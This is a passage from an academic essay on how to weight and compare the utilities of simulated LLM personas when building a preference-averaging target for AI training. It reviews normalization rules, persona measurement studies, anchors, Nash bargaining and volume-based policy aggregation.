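Someone who proposes a normalization rule might mean it as a factual claim about how strengths of preference compare between people. Variance normalization would then mean that everyone's preferences over the outcome list have the same standard deviation in real strength, and range normalization would mean that the gap in strength between best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. Both can be true only if the ratio of range to standard deviation is the same for everyone, which people's fitted utilities can help to check.

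To support either claim, researchers would need a sign of intensity that doesn't come from the fitted utilities, and evidence that it means the same thing in different people. If distress were such a sign, they could check whether people facing deportation are more distressed by their worst outcome than people facing a small tax increase are by theirs. If so, the factual claim that everyone's utilities have equal ranges would be false. Researchers with such a sign would have little reason to normalize, since they could use the measured intensities directly. As a claim of fact, normalization is therefore most useful as a rough guess when we know nothing about how much each person cares. Errors in such a guess tend to cancel out in a large group, unless the people whose intensity we underestimate mostly want the same thing.

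The rule might instead be meant as a fairness rule that overrides differences in intensity, as elections do. Evidence that some people care more wouldn't refute it. Its defenders need a moral argument that people are entitled to equal influence even when some have more at stake, and a reason for measuring influence the way they do, whether by variance, range or something else. They also give up the usual utilitarian claim that the outcome with the highest total does people the most good.

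Finally, the rule might be a convention for reaching agreement where no fact exists. This is close to how Robbins saw the assumption that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. A convention can't be inaccurate, so nobody needs to measure intensity. But its supporters need a reason to think that there is no fact, or at least none that anyone could discover, because otherwise they may be agreeing to a mistake. They also need to explain why everyone should accept this convention rather than another. That is easy for translation, since nobody loses anything if "Gavagai" means "rabbit." But a utility scale helps decide who gets the park and who gets the road, so people who would do better under a different scale have a reason to object. They would have less reason if everyone had agreed on the rule before seeing the outcome list, when nobody could tell whose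 preferences it would favor.

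## Do a language model's answers in character show how strongly a person cares?

A developer who wants each persona's weight to reflect how much people care needs evidence of how much they care, but a simulated panel provides only a language model's answers. Suppose a simulated nurse prefers a clinic to a stadium and a stadium to a road. Comparisons within this persona might show that the nurse prefers the clinic to the stadium more strongly than the stadium to the road. Comparisons between personas might show that the nurse's preference for the clinic is stronger than a simulated banker's preference for the stadium.

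The mean-utility target needs comparisons within each persona to set the spacing of its utilities, and comparisons between personas to set their weights. Researchers can try to measure how strongly a persona cares through repeated choices, ratings, lotteries, or trade-offs against money or years of life. Each method can provide some information about spacing, but none provides information about weights without a further assumption.

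### Repeated choices

When people answer the same question several times, they often waver less if they care more. If personas did the same, how often they made each choice would reflect how strongly they cared. But the model starts again from the profile for each of a persona's twenty answers, and a short profile fits thousands of people, so the answers don't come from one person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a few demographic traits leave so much unspecified that two runs can produce different individuals.

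Suppose half the nurses who fit a profile passionately support a gun-control law and half passionately oppose it. A model that reproduced the group's answers perfectly would back the law in about 10 answers out of 20, and the fitted utility gap would be near zero, as it would for a persona with no opinion. If 90% of the same nurses mildly favored a new bus route, the gap would be 1.28 noise units. How often the model chose an option would measure how much the people who fit the profile agree rather than how much they care. A long life story in the prompt, which Kang and colleagues describe as a way to settle on a single individual, should reduce this problem.

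Actual models often produce too little disagreement. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), which simulates people in Turkey, finds that independent agents cluster on the model's default answer. If that turned a 60–40 split into 95–5, the fitted utility gap would rise from 0.25 to 1.64 even though nobody's preferences had become stronger.

Order effects can also hide preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent. Their main evidence is that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models, which makes it unlikely that a constant letter hides many strong preferences. When they had no clear favorite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B." Larger models did this less often.

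Averaging over both option orders could still hide weak preferences. Suppose a model prefers the clinic by 0.5 noise units but has a bias worth 3 units toward whichever option is labeled A. The model would almost always pick the clinic as option A and pick it less than 1% of the time as option B, which averages to 50.3%. The fitted gap would be below 0.01 instead of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues studied this bias in models answering as themselves. If profiles change the bias, some personas will lose more of their weak preferences than others. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which correcting models' survey answers for order and labeling moved them toward an even spread over the options, so the question format may also create some of the consistency in the answers.

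The size of the gaps also depends on the model's training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its risk tolerance, and measured how far the log-odds of its answers moved. It tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of models, each a model before and after further training. The further training multiplied the average effect by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the pair.

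The changes were uneven, whereas a single multiplier for everything would have been harmless in an average. In the model OLMo-3, an early stage of training enlarged the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but shrank the effect of gender in all three tasks. Two developers using different versions of one model could therefore disagree about how much gender affects the strength of a persona's answers relative to other attributes. The version with larger effects also sometimes fit human survey data worse, although adjusting the temperature mostly fixed this.

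### Ratings

Asking a persona to rate outcomes from 0 to 100 avoids inferring intensity from noise, but the same number can mean different things to different people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how far European Social Survey respondents' answers fall from the middle of the scale, and finds that social groups differ. A group that tends to answer "strongly agree" would seem to care more about everything.

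Personas tend to give less extreme answers than real people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer the same workplace questionnaires as those employees. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the personas and 1.19 for the people. The models used the ends of the scale too little and the midpoint too much. Neither an instruction to avoid such biases nor examples of real people's answers made the personas match the humans.

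Some researchers let the model answer in words and then convert the answer into a number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) finds that using the same model for both steps biases the result, and recommends scoring the text by how close its meaning is to that of reference answers. But the model still writes the text. In the simulated citizen assembly, the prompt told citizens to speak with an accent, tone and word choice that matched their profiles. If researchers rated free-text answers from such citizens, they could easily mistake emotional speech for a strong preference.

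### Lotteries

Lotteries leave each persona's unit arbitrary, but they can show whether its utilities have the right spacing. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow the expected-utility rule, using some lotteries with stated probabilities and others based on events, such as an upcoming election, whose odds the model had to judge. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam tended to have a smaller average departure from the rule, with a correlation of −0.87 for the lotteries with stated probabilities.

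Nobody appears to have repeated the test on personas, and a persona's good score would be harder to interpret. Real people often violate expected-utility theory, so a persona that followed it closely might be a poor imitation of a person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people with "digital twins," personas built from a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, and lists excessive rationality among five ways the twins distort human behavior.

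Personas can also be too cautious. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini simulate the respondents in four real data sets of lottery choices. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the people they imitated, and the results differed between English and Chinese prompts.

Such caution would make outcomes in the middle of a person's ranking score too high. Suppose a person values money in proportion to the amount, so a coin flip between $10,000 and nothing is worth $5,000 to them. A persona whose utility is the square root of the amount would value the same flip at only $2,500. If nothing gets 0 and $10,000 gets 1, then $2,500 is worth 0.25 to the person but 0.5 to the persona. If every persona were too cautious in this way, the target would favor compromises that nobody likes much.

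Models also vary too little in their attitudes to risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, the model that played the citizens in the assembly, on a foraging game with predators. Fitted risk preferences had a standard deviation of 0.19 across its simulated players and 0.33 across humans. The simulated players had no profiles, so some narrowness is unsurprising. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that different models cluster in a narrow part of the human range. A developer could widen the range by writing a risk attitude into each profile, but the added variety would come from the developer.

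### Trade-offs

A trade-off states the value of one thing as an amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how models trade off lives in different countries by fitting

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

where N is the number of lives saved in country X. If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in the first are as good as N₂ in the second when

N₁/N₂ = exp[(b₂ − b₁)/a]

The scale cancels in this ratio, as it does when marketing analysts take ratios of coefficients, so trade-offs are a good measure of how strongly a persona cares about one thing relative to another.

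Comparing how strongly personas care requires a unit that is worth the same to everyone. Suppose two personas would each pay $500 toward a clinic, but one earns $20,000 a year and the other earns $2 million. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the payment lowers the poorer persona's well-being about a hundred times as much. Years of life are a fairer unit than dollars, but their value also varies between people. Someone with a painful illness might give up a year more readily than someone in good health, and people differ in how much they discount years far in the future.

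The model may also get the trade-offs wrong. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) simulated the respondents to a survey about home heating. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, matched 77% of individual choices, which the researchers judged insufficient for practical use. Even a model that matched more choices could give the wrong figure for how much extra a household would pay for cleaner heat, because many choices are easy to predict. Asking the model for that amount directly may not help. Mazeika and colleagues report that models' direct answers reject valuing one country's lives above another's even when their choices imply it.

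### Do stronger preferences produce more effort?

If fitted utilities measured how much a model cares, we might expect it to work harder for outcomes with higher utilities. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. But when the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a reward, judges preferred the version written for the high-utility reward only 51.2% of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

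The models could have written better. Adding a direct appeal for effort to the prompt produced the better text 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. When the promised reward was funding for a harmful cause, the models wrote worse than with no reward, winning 40.5% of comparisons. So the judges could detect differences in quality, but the fitted utilities did not produce any.

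This is strong evidence against treating a utility gap as a measure of motivation, at least for a model without a persona. It doesn't show that the gaps are meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and their refusals. People's measured preferences can also fail to predict their behavior. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people chose between gambles, then played a game about a race to develop AI. The risk attitudes measured by the gambles had almost no relation to how often people made unsafe moves in the game.

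Giving a model a persona might make it try harder for the outcomes its character wants, but that could just be the model following instructions. *Humans Are More Diverse* interprets an assigned attitude to risk as a prominent instruction about how to behave, not as the equivalent of a person's stable disposition.

### Too little variety, and sometimes too much

The most direct evidence about personas comes from comparing their answers with those of the people they represent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) does this for four data sets, one of them from Peng and colleagues' experiments. The table compares the spread of simulated and human answers.

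| Study | What the spread describes | Simulated spread as a share of human spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Different people's answers in Peng and colleagues' experiments | 63% |
| Ahn and colleagues | Different people's answers in an earlier survey of the same participants | 58% |
| Ahn and colleagues | Different people's answers in a collection of social science experiments | 49% |
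| Ahn and colleagues | Different people's answers in a 2016 U.S. election survey | 99% |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | One person's answers to different questions | 66% |
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* | Risk preferences, without personas | 58% |

The election survey is the exception. Its simulated answers came from GPT-3, an older model without the assistant training that chatbots now receive. This fits Kang and colleagues' view that personas are flat because assistant training teaches a model to speak in one consistent voice. They found that models reproduced more of the variety in human dialogue before this training than after it. The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, because they studied conversation, not preferences, and the election data cover only four questions.

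Even personas with the right spread may have the wrong preferences. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. One survey asked people the same questions twice, so the researchers could separate stable deviations from noise. Stable deviations accounted for 61.2% of the variance: 6.4 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers to everything, and 54.8 points came from people's views on particular questions.

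The model recovered about a third of the general tendency to answer everything higher, but only about a tenth of the variation in views on particular questions. The views matter more for a mean-utility target because they are the preferences it is supposed to average. The general tendency shifts all of a person's utilities by the same amount, which doesn't change how the target ranks options.

The model did better on the ten questions about which policies people support, where it recovered about a quarter of the variation in views on particular questions, compared with about 1% on the other 29. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retraining a model on human answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but more than halved the share of variance that the model recovered from people's views on particular questions. Making a panel look as varied as the public therefore doesn't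 guarantee that the right personas hold the right views.

Peng and colleagues' own analysis supports this. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, not much better than the 0.145 for personas with only demographic information. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also finds that twins can reproduce average effects but provide little information about who differs from the average. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that how much real subgroups disagreed correlated weakly, or even negatively, with how much their personas disagreed.

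Flattening can harm a raw average less than these results suggest. Person i's true utility is u_i(x) = m(x) + d_i(x), where m(x) is the average over everyone and d_i(x) is that person's deviation from it. A simulator that returned m(x) + 0.1·d_i(x) would lose nine tenths of every deviation, but the average would still be m(x) because the deviations average to zero. This assumes that the numbers are comparable between people and that the model gets the averages right. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins' average answers typically differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation.

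The effect on normalization is worse, because flattened personas have similarly shaped utilities, so the same option wins under every rescaling rule. In the six-persona example, X won under range normalization and Y won under variance normalization. If a simulator had given all six personas the panel's average utilities, Z would have won under every rule. A developer who tried several rules on a simulated panel and always got the same winner might conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter, when the simulated personas are just too similar to show a difference.

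Personas can also differ too much. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 profiles that set five personality traits to low, neutral or high. In the models that followed the profiles most closely, high and low personas differed by more than six standard deviations on a personality test, and by 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, which are typically below 0.5. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the personas were assigned high or low traits, but even the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait differ by only about four times the standard deviation within each third.

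On moral questions, the same personas often gave nearly identical answers. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in their judgments, and Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona in 17 of 131 scenarios. No single correction factor could undo both errors, because the same model can exaggerate differences between personas on one set of questions and erase them on another.

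### One model playing everyone

There is still a serious argument that personas are easier to compare than people. If two people fill in a questionnaire, their scores may differ only because they use the scale differently. A single network produces all the personas' answers, using the same prompt template and temperature. Suppose it has an internal measure of how good each outcome is for the current character, and turns that measure into choices by the same process for every character. The link between strength of preference and choice frequency would then be the same for all personas, as raw averaging in noise units assumes.

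The model would play much the same role as the single judge in Harsanyi's theory of extended preferences, who imagines being each person in turn and applies one scale throughout. A fixed link between preference and behavior is an assumption about separate minds when the respondents are human, but with personas it is a claim about one computer program, whose internal workings researchers can examine.

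Gilg and colleagues found something close to such an internal measure. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict how much Gemma-3-27B's default assistant persona liked various tasks. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the fitted utilities. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, while the model played six other personas. It predicted each persona's utilities better than the assistant's utilities did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of 0.243 with the probe's predictions and −0.146 with the assistant's utilities.

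The probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. The researchers changed the model's choices by adding this direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Averaged over the six personas, the chance that the model chose a task rose from about 5% with the strongest subtraction to about 95% with the strongest addition. So the model seems to represent "good for this character" in partly the same way for different characters.

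### A shared direction is not a shared unit

Gilg and colleagues measured the probe's success by correlation, which ignores scale, so their result doesn't show that the personas share a scale. A unit of utility could correspond to ten times as much activation in one persona as in another without changing any of the correlations.

We could instead compare the probe's readings directly. Gilg and colleagues had the model complete harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. The probe scored the harmless versions higher by an average of 4.52 when the model acted as the assistant, and the harmful ones higher by 1.15 when it acted as the evil persona. Taken at face value, the assistant's preference is about four times as strong as the evil persona's.

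But the probe was trained on the assistant's choices, and Gilg and colleagues found that probes are biased toward the persona they were trained on. If the evil persona represented its preferences along a direction about 75 degrees away from the assistant's, the probe would pick up only a quarter of their strength. The two personas' preferences could then be equally strong and still produce these readings.

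Steering suggests a better measure. Suppose a persona prefers one task by g, its noise has standard deviation s, and a push of size c adds kc to the utility gap. The chance of choosing that task is then

Φ[(g + kc)/s]

and the push that makes the choice a coin flip is c = −g/k. The noise drops out, so a persona would not gain weight merely by answering more consistently. A researcher could use the size of this push as a measure of intensity, but only if k is the same for every persona. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, the total change in choice probability ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across personas. This could reflect differences in g, s or k, and nothing in the choices themselves tells us which.

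### The model's opinion of people

Even if researchers found a common internal scale, it would measure how much the model represents each character as caring. A model might have learned from novels and online arguments that young activists are passionate and elderly farmers are stoical. It could then apply one scale consistently and still give the farmers too little weight. Peng and colleagues include stereotyping in their list of distortions, and the assembly's prompt encouraged it by instructing citizens to take into account the biases that fit their profiles.

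A defender can reply that the model's opinion may still be accurate. People's everyday judgments about who cares more are opinions too, and a language model is trained on far more first-hand accounts of other people's lives than any human judge has read. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results give this some support. Changing only a persona's job role moved its answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees. Changing its education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among the real employees. But these are differences in average answers, and a model could reproduce them while misestimating how strongly each group feels.

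This procedure also differs from Harsanyi's, in which an observer ranks being the nurse with a clinic against being the banker with a stadium, in a single list. A language model that plays the nurse and then the banker never makes that comparison. A researcher could instead ask the model, out of character, whose preference is stronger. Fitting one Thurstonian model to many such answers would put all the personas on one scale. That scale would be explicitly the language model's opinion, which would make it easier to check for stereotypes than a scale implicit in the noise of role-played answers.

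### A test against real people

Opinions about how much people care are predictions, so researchers could test them. No published study appears to have done this, but most of what such a study needs already exists. A researcher would recruit several hundred people, build a persona from each person's profile, and ask both the people and the personas to compare the same outcomes, using only outcomes that the profiles don't mention.

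The researcher would also measure how strongly the people care without relying on how consistent their choices are. For example, they could decide how much of a cash payment to give to a campaign for a policy they favor, or how many minutes of dull work to do for it. They could also say which of two favored policies they would give up to secure the other.

That last question is enough to test intensity within a persona, because each person answers it by comparing their own preferences. The researcher should first subtract the average answer, as Ahn and colleagues do. Otherwise a persona could score well just because everybody cares more about war than about the color of buses. Reassigning the personas to the wrong people would also help. When Ahn and colleagues did this, the share of individual variation that the model explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.04%, so the small signal they had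 found came from the profiles.

To test comparisons between personas, let S_i be the standard deviation of persona i's utilities in noise units, and let H_i be the standard deviation of the matching person's measured intensities over the same outcomes. The researcher would then fit

log H_i = α + β log S_i

If β is 1, people's intensities are on average proportional to their personas' utilities, which supports raw averaging. If β is 0, a persona's spread doesn't predict the person's, and the best guess is to give everyone the same spread, as variance normalization does. For values in between, the researcher could multiply each persona's raw utilities by S_i^(β−1). If β is 0.2, a persona with four times another's spread would have about 1.3 times the other's spread after this rescaling.

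A study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two spreads, and about 800 for a correlation of 0.1. Measuring everyone twice would show how much of H_i is noise, and therefore how well any simulator could predict H_i.

The human measurements would still depend on assumptions about what is equal between people, since donations also depend on income and minutes of work on free time. The researcher could correct for both, but a result that held across several measures with different weaknesses would be more convincing than a result from just one. A clear failure would be easier to interpret. If the personas' spreads didn't predict donations, work or anything else, there would be little reason to let them set the weights.

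The researcher should also check the errors separately by age, sex, income and party. If older people's personas consistently had less spread in their utilities than the people themselves, raw averaging would underweight their preferences, even if the overall correlation looked good.

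## Can the comparison of scales be avoided?

Until someone tests whether personas' utilities predict how much people care, a developer has little evidence for preferring one set of weights to another. A method that avoids this choice would help. The developer could set everyone's scale by an outcome that seems equally valuable to all, use a rule whose result doesn't depend on scale, or train the AI only on comparisons that have the same result under many rescaling rules.

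### Anchors

List suggested stipulating that a particular gain is equal for everybody. A developer could do this with two shared outcomes, or *anchors*, such as gaining a year of healthy life and gaining nothing. If g is the better outcome and b the worse, persona i's weight is

w_i = 1/[u_i(g) − u_i(b)]

Economists have often proposed setting a "good" option to 1 and a "bad" one to 0, and *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that others have criticized the idea almost as often. With shared anchors, unlike with range normalization, adding an outcome doesn't change the weights as long as the fitted gap between the anchors stays the same.

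Shared anchors aren't neutral, because the choice of anchor can change what the AI does. Suppose one persona values a chicken's life as much as a human's, while another values a human's life a million times as much as a chicken's. If we set the value of saving a human to 1 for both, saving a chicken is worth 1 to the first persona and 0.000001 to the second. The average value of saving a chicken is then about 0.5, so the AI would save three chickens rather than one person. If we instead set the value of saving a chicken to 1 for both, saving a human is worth 1 to the first persona and 1,000,000 to the second. The average value of saving a human is then about 500,000, so the AI would save one person rather than 400,000 chickens.

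More generally, let r_i be the number of chickens that persona i considers as valuable as one human. Anchoring on the chicken makes the AI's exchange rate the ordinary mean of the r_i. Anchoring on the human makes it the harmonic mean, n/Σ(1/r_i), which is lower unless all the r_i are equal. The choice of anchor therefore changes the result unless all personas trade one anchor for the other at the same rate.

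Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on weighing animals' interests, argues that this is another form of the problem of interpersonal comparison. The title refers to a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Whichever you pick, the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. That averages to 25% more, so it seems you should always swap. Ackermans (2025) attributes some versions of this fallacy to ignoring variation in the unit of measurement.

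The essay also explains when an anchor works. If we have a single measure of happiness and are only unsure how much of it an elephant has, we can fix the human value and average over the possibilities. One could defend the human anchor for chickens in the same way, since we know human suffering from our own experience and understand animals by comparison. That defense is reasonable when one person is unsure what chickens feel, but it doesn't help when two personas agree about what chickens feel and care about it to different degrees.

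Money is a convenient anchor, but an extra $1,000 usually matters more to poor people than to rich ones, so dividing each person's utilities by the value they place on that money gives poor people less weight. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that this effect could compound if the weights also determined who received money, because people who received less would value each dollar more and their weight would fall further. The same commenter suggests using a small fraction of everything a person owns instead of a dollar.

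The choice between these two units can reverse a decision. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, compare a tax on one good with a tax on another that raises the same revenue from three households. One household has twice the income of the others and spends most of it on the first good. If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, taxing the first good causes a total loss of 0.65 and taxing the second causes 0.88. If the unit is money at fixed reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks better. Caradonna and Raines prefer the proportional unit because the same physical change then raises every household's utility by the same amount, wherever it starts. They don't claim that the households would feel the change equally.

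*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first released in 2014) gives an early statement of the problem for AI. Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn a model of each human, let the modeled people explore a simulated future and rate it from 0 to 1, and average the ratings. He accepted that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's numbers, but thought that refusing to combine them would make one person a dictator. He compared the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote." The limits cap each person's influence but don't make it equal. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. The limits are also anchors, so the average is fair only if 0 and 1 mean the same thing to everyone.

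### Multiplying instead of adding

Reducing Suffering's essay prefers to treat conflicting moral views as factions in a parliament that bargain with each other. The best-known formula for a fair bargain is the *Nash product*, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It multiplies everyone's gains over a baseline d_i, usually what each person would get without an agreement:

N(x) = [u_1(x) − d_1] × [u_2(x) − d_2] × … × [u_n(x) − d_n]

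Multiplying one persona's utilities and baseline by ten multiplies every outcome's score by ten, so the ranking stays the same. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which rescaling one player's utility changes an efficiency measure based on the sum of utilities but not one based on the Nash product.

The rule works only if the baseline is low enough for everyone to gain. Setting it at each persona's worst outcome, the obvious choice, gives every outcome in the six-persona example a score of zero. D's worst outcomes are all those except Z, and Z is the worst outcome for the B personas, so every product contains a zero.

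Lotteries solve this. X is at least as good as R, S and T for everyone, so we need only the probabilities of X, Y and Z. Each B persona's expected gain is 2p_X, each O persona's is 1 + p_Y, and D's is 8p_Z. The product is

(2p_X)² × (1 + p_Y)³ × 8p_Z

which is largest when X has a probability of 2/3 and Z has a probability of 1/3. The result would be the same if D's utility for Z were 3 or 80, because that number multiplies every lottery's score equally. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the Nash product to lotteries over statements that a language model writes for a group with conflicting opinions.

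A lottery is a sensible way to share out a long series of similar decisions. It is harder to accept for a single irreversible one, where D would have a one-in-three chance of imposing Z on the B personas. A lottery also can't serve as a mean-utility target, because its Nash score isn't the average of its outcomes' scores, so the developer would have to train the AI to choose each outcome with the right probability.

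Another solution is to lower the baseline, but then the choice of baseline can change which outcome wins. If the baseline is a flood that every persona puts half a noise unit below its worst outcome, X beats Z by 10.5 to 7.2. If it is an earthquake two noise units below the worst outcome, Z beats X by 1,080 to 864. With a baseline as remote as the asteroid, the Nash product ranks outcomes almost exactly as a sum would if each persona's utilities were divided by its distance from the asteroid.

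Even with an agreed baseline, using the Nash product involves comparing people. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of their gains, so a 10% larger gain counts equally for everyone. Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sums, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product can all be written as sums in a common unit and differ only in the unit. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash's solution as a "collective" normalization, in which each person's scale depends on everyone's preferences. In the six-persona example, the winning lottery also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights of 3/4 for each B persona, 1 for each O persona and 3/8 for D.

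According to *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), deciding which transformations of people's costs should leave the ranking unchanged essentially determines the form of the rule. A developer who wants a rule that ignores scale has therefore already made a substantive choice.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid adding utilities by counting how many alternatives each person likes less than a given one. They consider several agents with different goals in the same environment. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

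They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid. An agent's score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume that the agent ranks below that policy, so a score of 0.9 means the agent prefers the policy to 90% of the alternatives. Multiplying the agent's rewards by any positive number doesn't change the score.

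A developer can add the scores, which gives a version of the Borda rule, or use *quantile fairness*, which makes the lowest score as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every agent a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%. They also adapt the *proportional veto core*, under which 40% of the agents can block a policy if they all prefer every policy in a set that fills more than 60% of the volume. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies the same idea to very large sets of written statements, which are closer to the outcomes that personas compare than policies are.

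Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties varied randomly in size. Maximizing the total reward almost ignored one agent. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for this rule and 0.02 for both Borda and quantile fairness. This is good evidence against raw averaging. But the experiment didn't include a sum of range-normalized rewards, so it doesn't show that volume scores are better than normalization.

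Like range normalization, the scores discard any difference in how much two agents care overall. They keep some information about the relative sizes of an agent's utility gaps, because policies can mix actions at random and the agent's ranking of those mixtures reflects the gaps. The ordinary Borda rule for a finite list discards that information too. In the six-persona example, Y wins with 19 points to X's 17.5, and Z would get its 14.5 points whether D preferred it by 8 units or by 0.1. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

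Measuring by volume also makes the result depend on the outcome list again. For a persona like D, who cares about only one of k outcomes, a lottery that gives that outcome a probability of z is better than a fraction 1 − (1 − z)^(k−1) of all lotteries. With six outcomes, a one-third chance of Z is better than 87% of them. With 373, a 1% chance is better than 98%. A developer using quantile fairness on the longer list would conclude that this persona was doing very well, although it would have only a 1% chance of getting the outcome it cares about.

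### Keeping only the stable comparisons

A developer can check which conclusions depend on the rule instead of looking for one rule. This would be useful in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which averages stakeholders' weights on different criteria after scaling each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and notes that the weights themselves could add up to 1 instead. If one stakeholder cares about only one criterion and another cares equally about four, including that one, the shared criterion counts three times as much as each of the others under the first method and five times as much under the second. Running both would show which transplant decisions depend on the method.

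For a panel of personas, the procedure could be:

1. Fit each persona's utilities several times, varying the prior, the noise shape and the stopping rule.
2. For each fit, compute the average under raw averaging, range normalization, variance normalization and any other rule with a serious argument behind it, such as measuring ranges over efficient outcomes only.
3. Repeat this with different outcome lists, leaving out outcomes in turn, merging near-copies, and adding or removing catastrophes.
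4. For every pair of outcomes, record which one has the higher average in each run.
5. Train the AI only on pairs in which the same outcome leads every time, and publish the list of pairs left out.

The comparisons that hold in every run can't form a cycle. If x beats y and y beats z in every run, x also beats z in every run.

In nine of the six-persona example's 15 pairs, the strict winner is the same under all seven rules in the earlier table: X beats R, S and T; Y and Z beat S and T; and R beats S and T. The rules disagree about X against Y, X against Z, Y against Z, and Z against R. Y and R tie under four rules, and S and T always tie. The procedure therefore rejects S and T but doesn't choose among X, Y and Z.

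Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, find a similar pattern in two-player games. No rule that treats the players alike ranks payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). But if the options are (4, 1) and (2, 2), maximizing the sum selects the first, maximizing the lower payoff selects the second, and maximizing the Nash product selects a coin flip between them.

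Agreement among seven formulas can also be a coincidence, so it helps to measure how wrong the weights would have to be to reverse a comparison. Let G be the total range-normalized advantage of x among personas who prefer x, and L the total advantage of y among those who prefer y. If each persona's correct weight is within a factor of k of its range-normalized weight, x stays ahead as long as k is less than √(G/L).

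| Comparison | G | L | Limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over S | 1.5 | 0 | None |
| R over S | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| Y over S | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Z over S | 1.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| X over Y | 2 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

Z beats S under all seven rules, but errors of about 22% in the weights could reverse the result. Changing the list can reverse other comparisons. For example, if we add a disaster that the O personas rate −3 and everyone else rates 0, S beats Y by 1.4 to 1.2 under range normalization.

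X's lead over R, S and T is the only comparison that holds under all positive weights, because no persona prefers those outcomes to X. If even one persona disagrees with a comparison, a large enough weight on that persona reverses it. A developer who allows every possible rule will therefore keep only the unanimous comparisons, while one who allows very few has nearly chosen a rule already. The developer needs to justify the set of allowed rules, preferably in writing before anyone sees which outcomes it favors.

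The share of pairs that survive can also mislead. It would be high for a list full of choices like a clinic against the asteroid, even if none of the questions people argue about were settled. The share among contested pairs, such as those where at least a fifth of the personas disagree with the majority, would be more informative.

The developer still has to decide what the AI should do about the remaining pairs. Training it to choose evenly between them would be a mistake. In the example, it would learn to be indifferent between X and Z and between Z and R, but also to prefer X to R, and no utility function fits all three. Leaving the pairs out of training avoids the contradiction, but the model will still answer based on its earlier preferences when it is given them. For choices that matter, the developer could instead train it to point out the disagreement and leave the decision to people.
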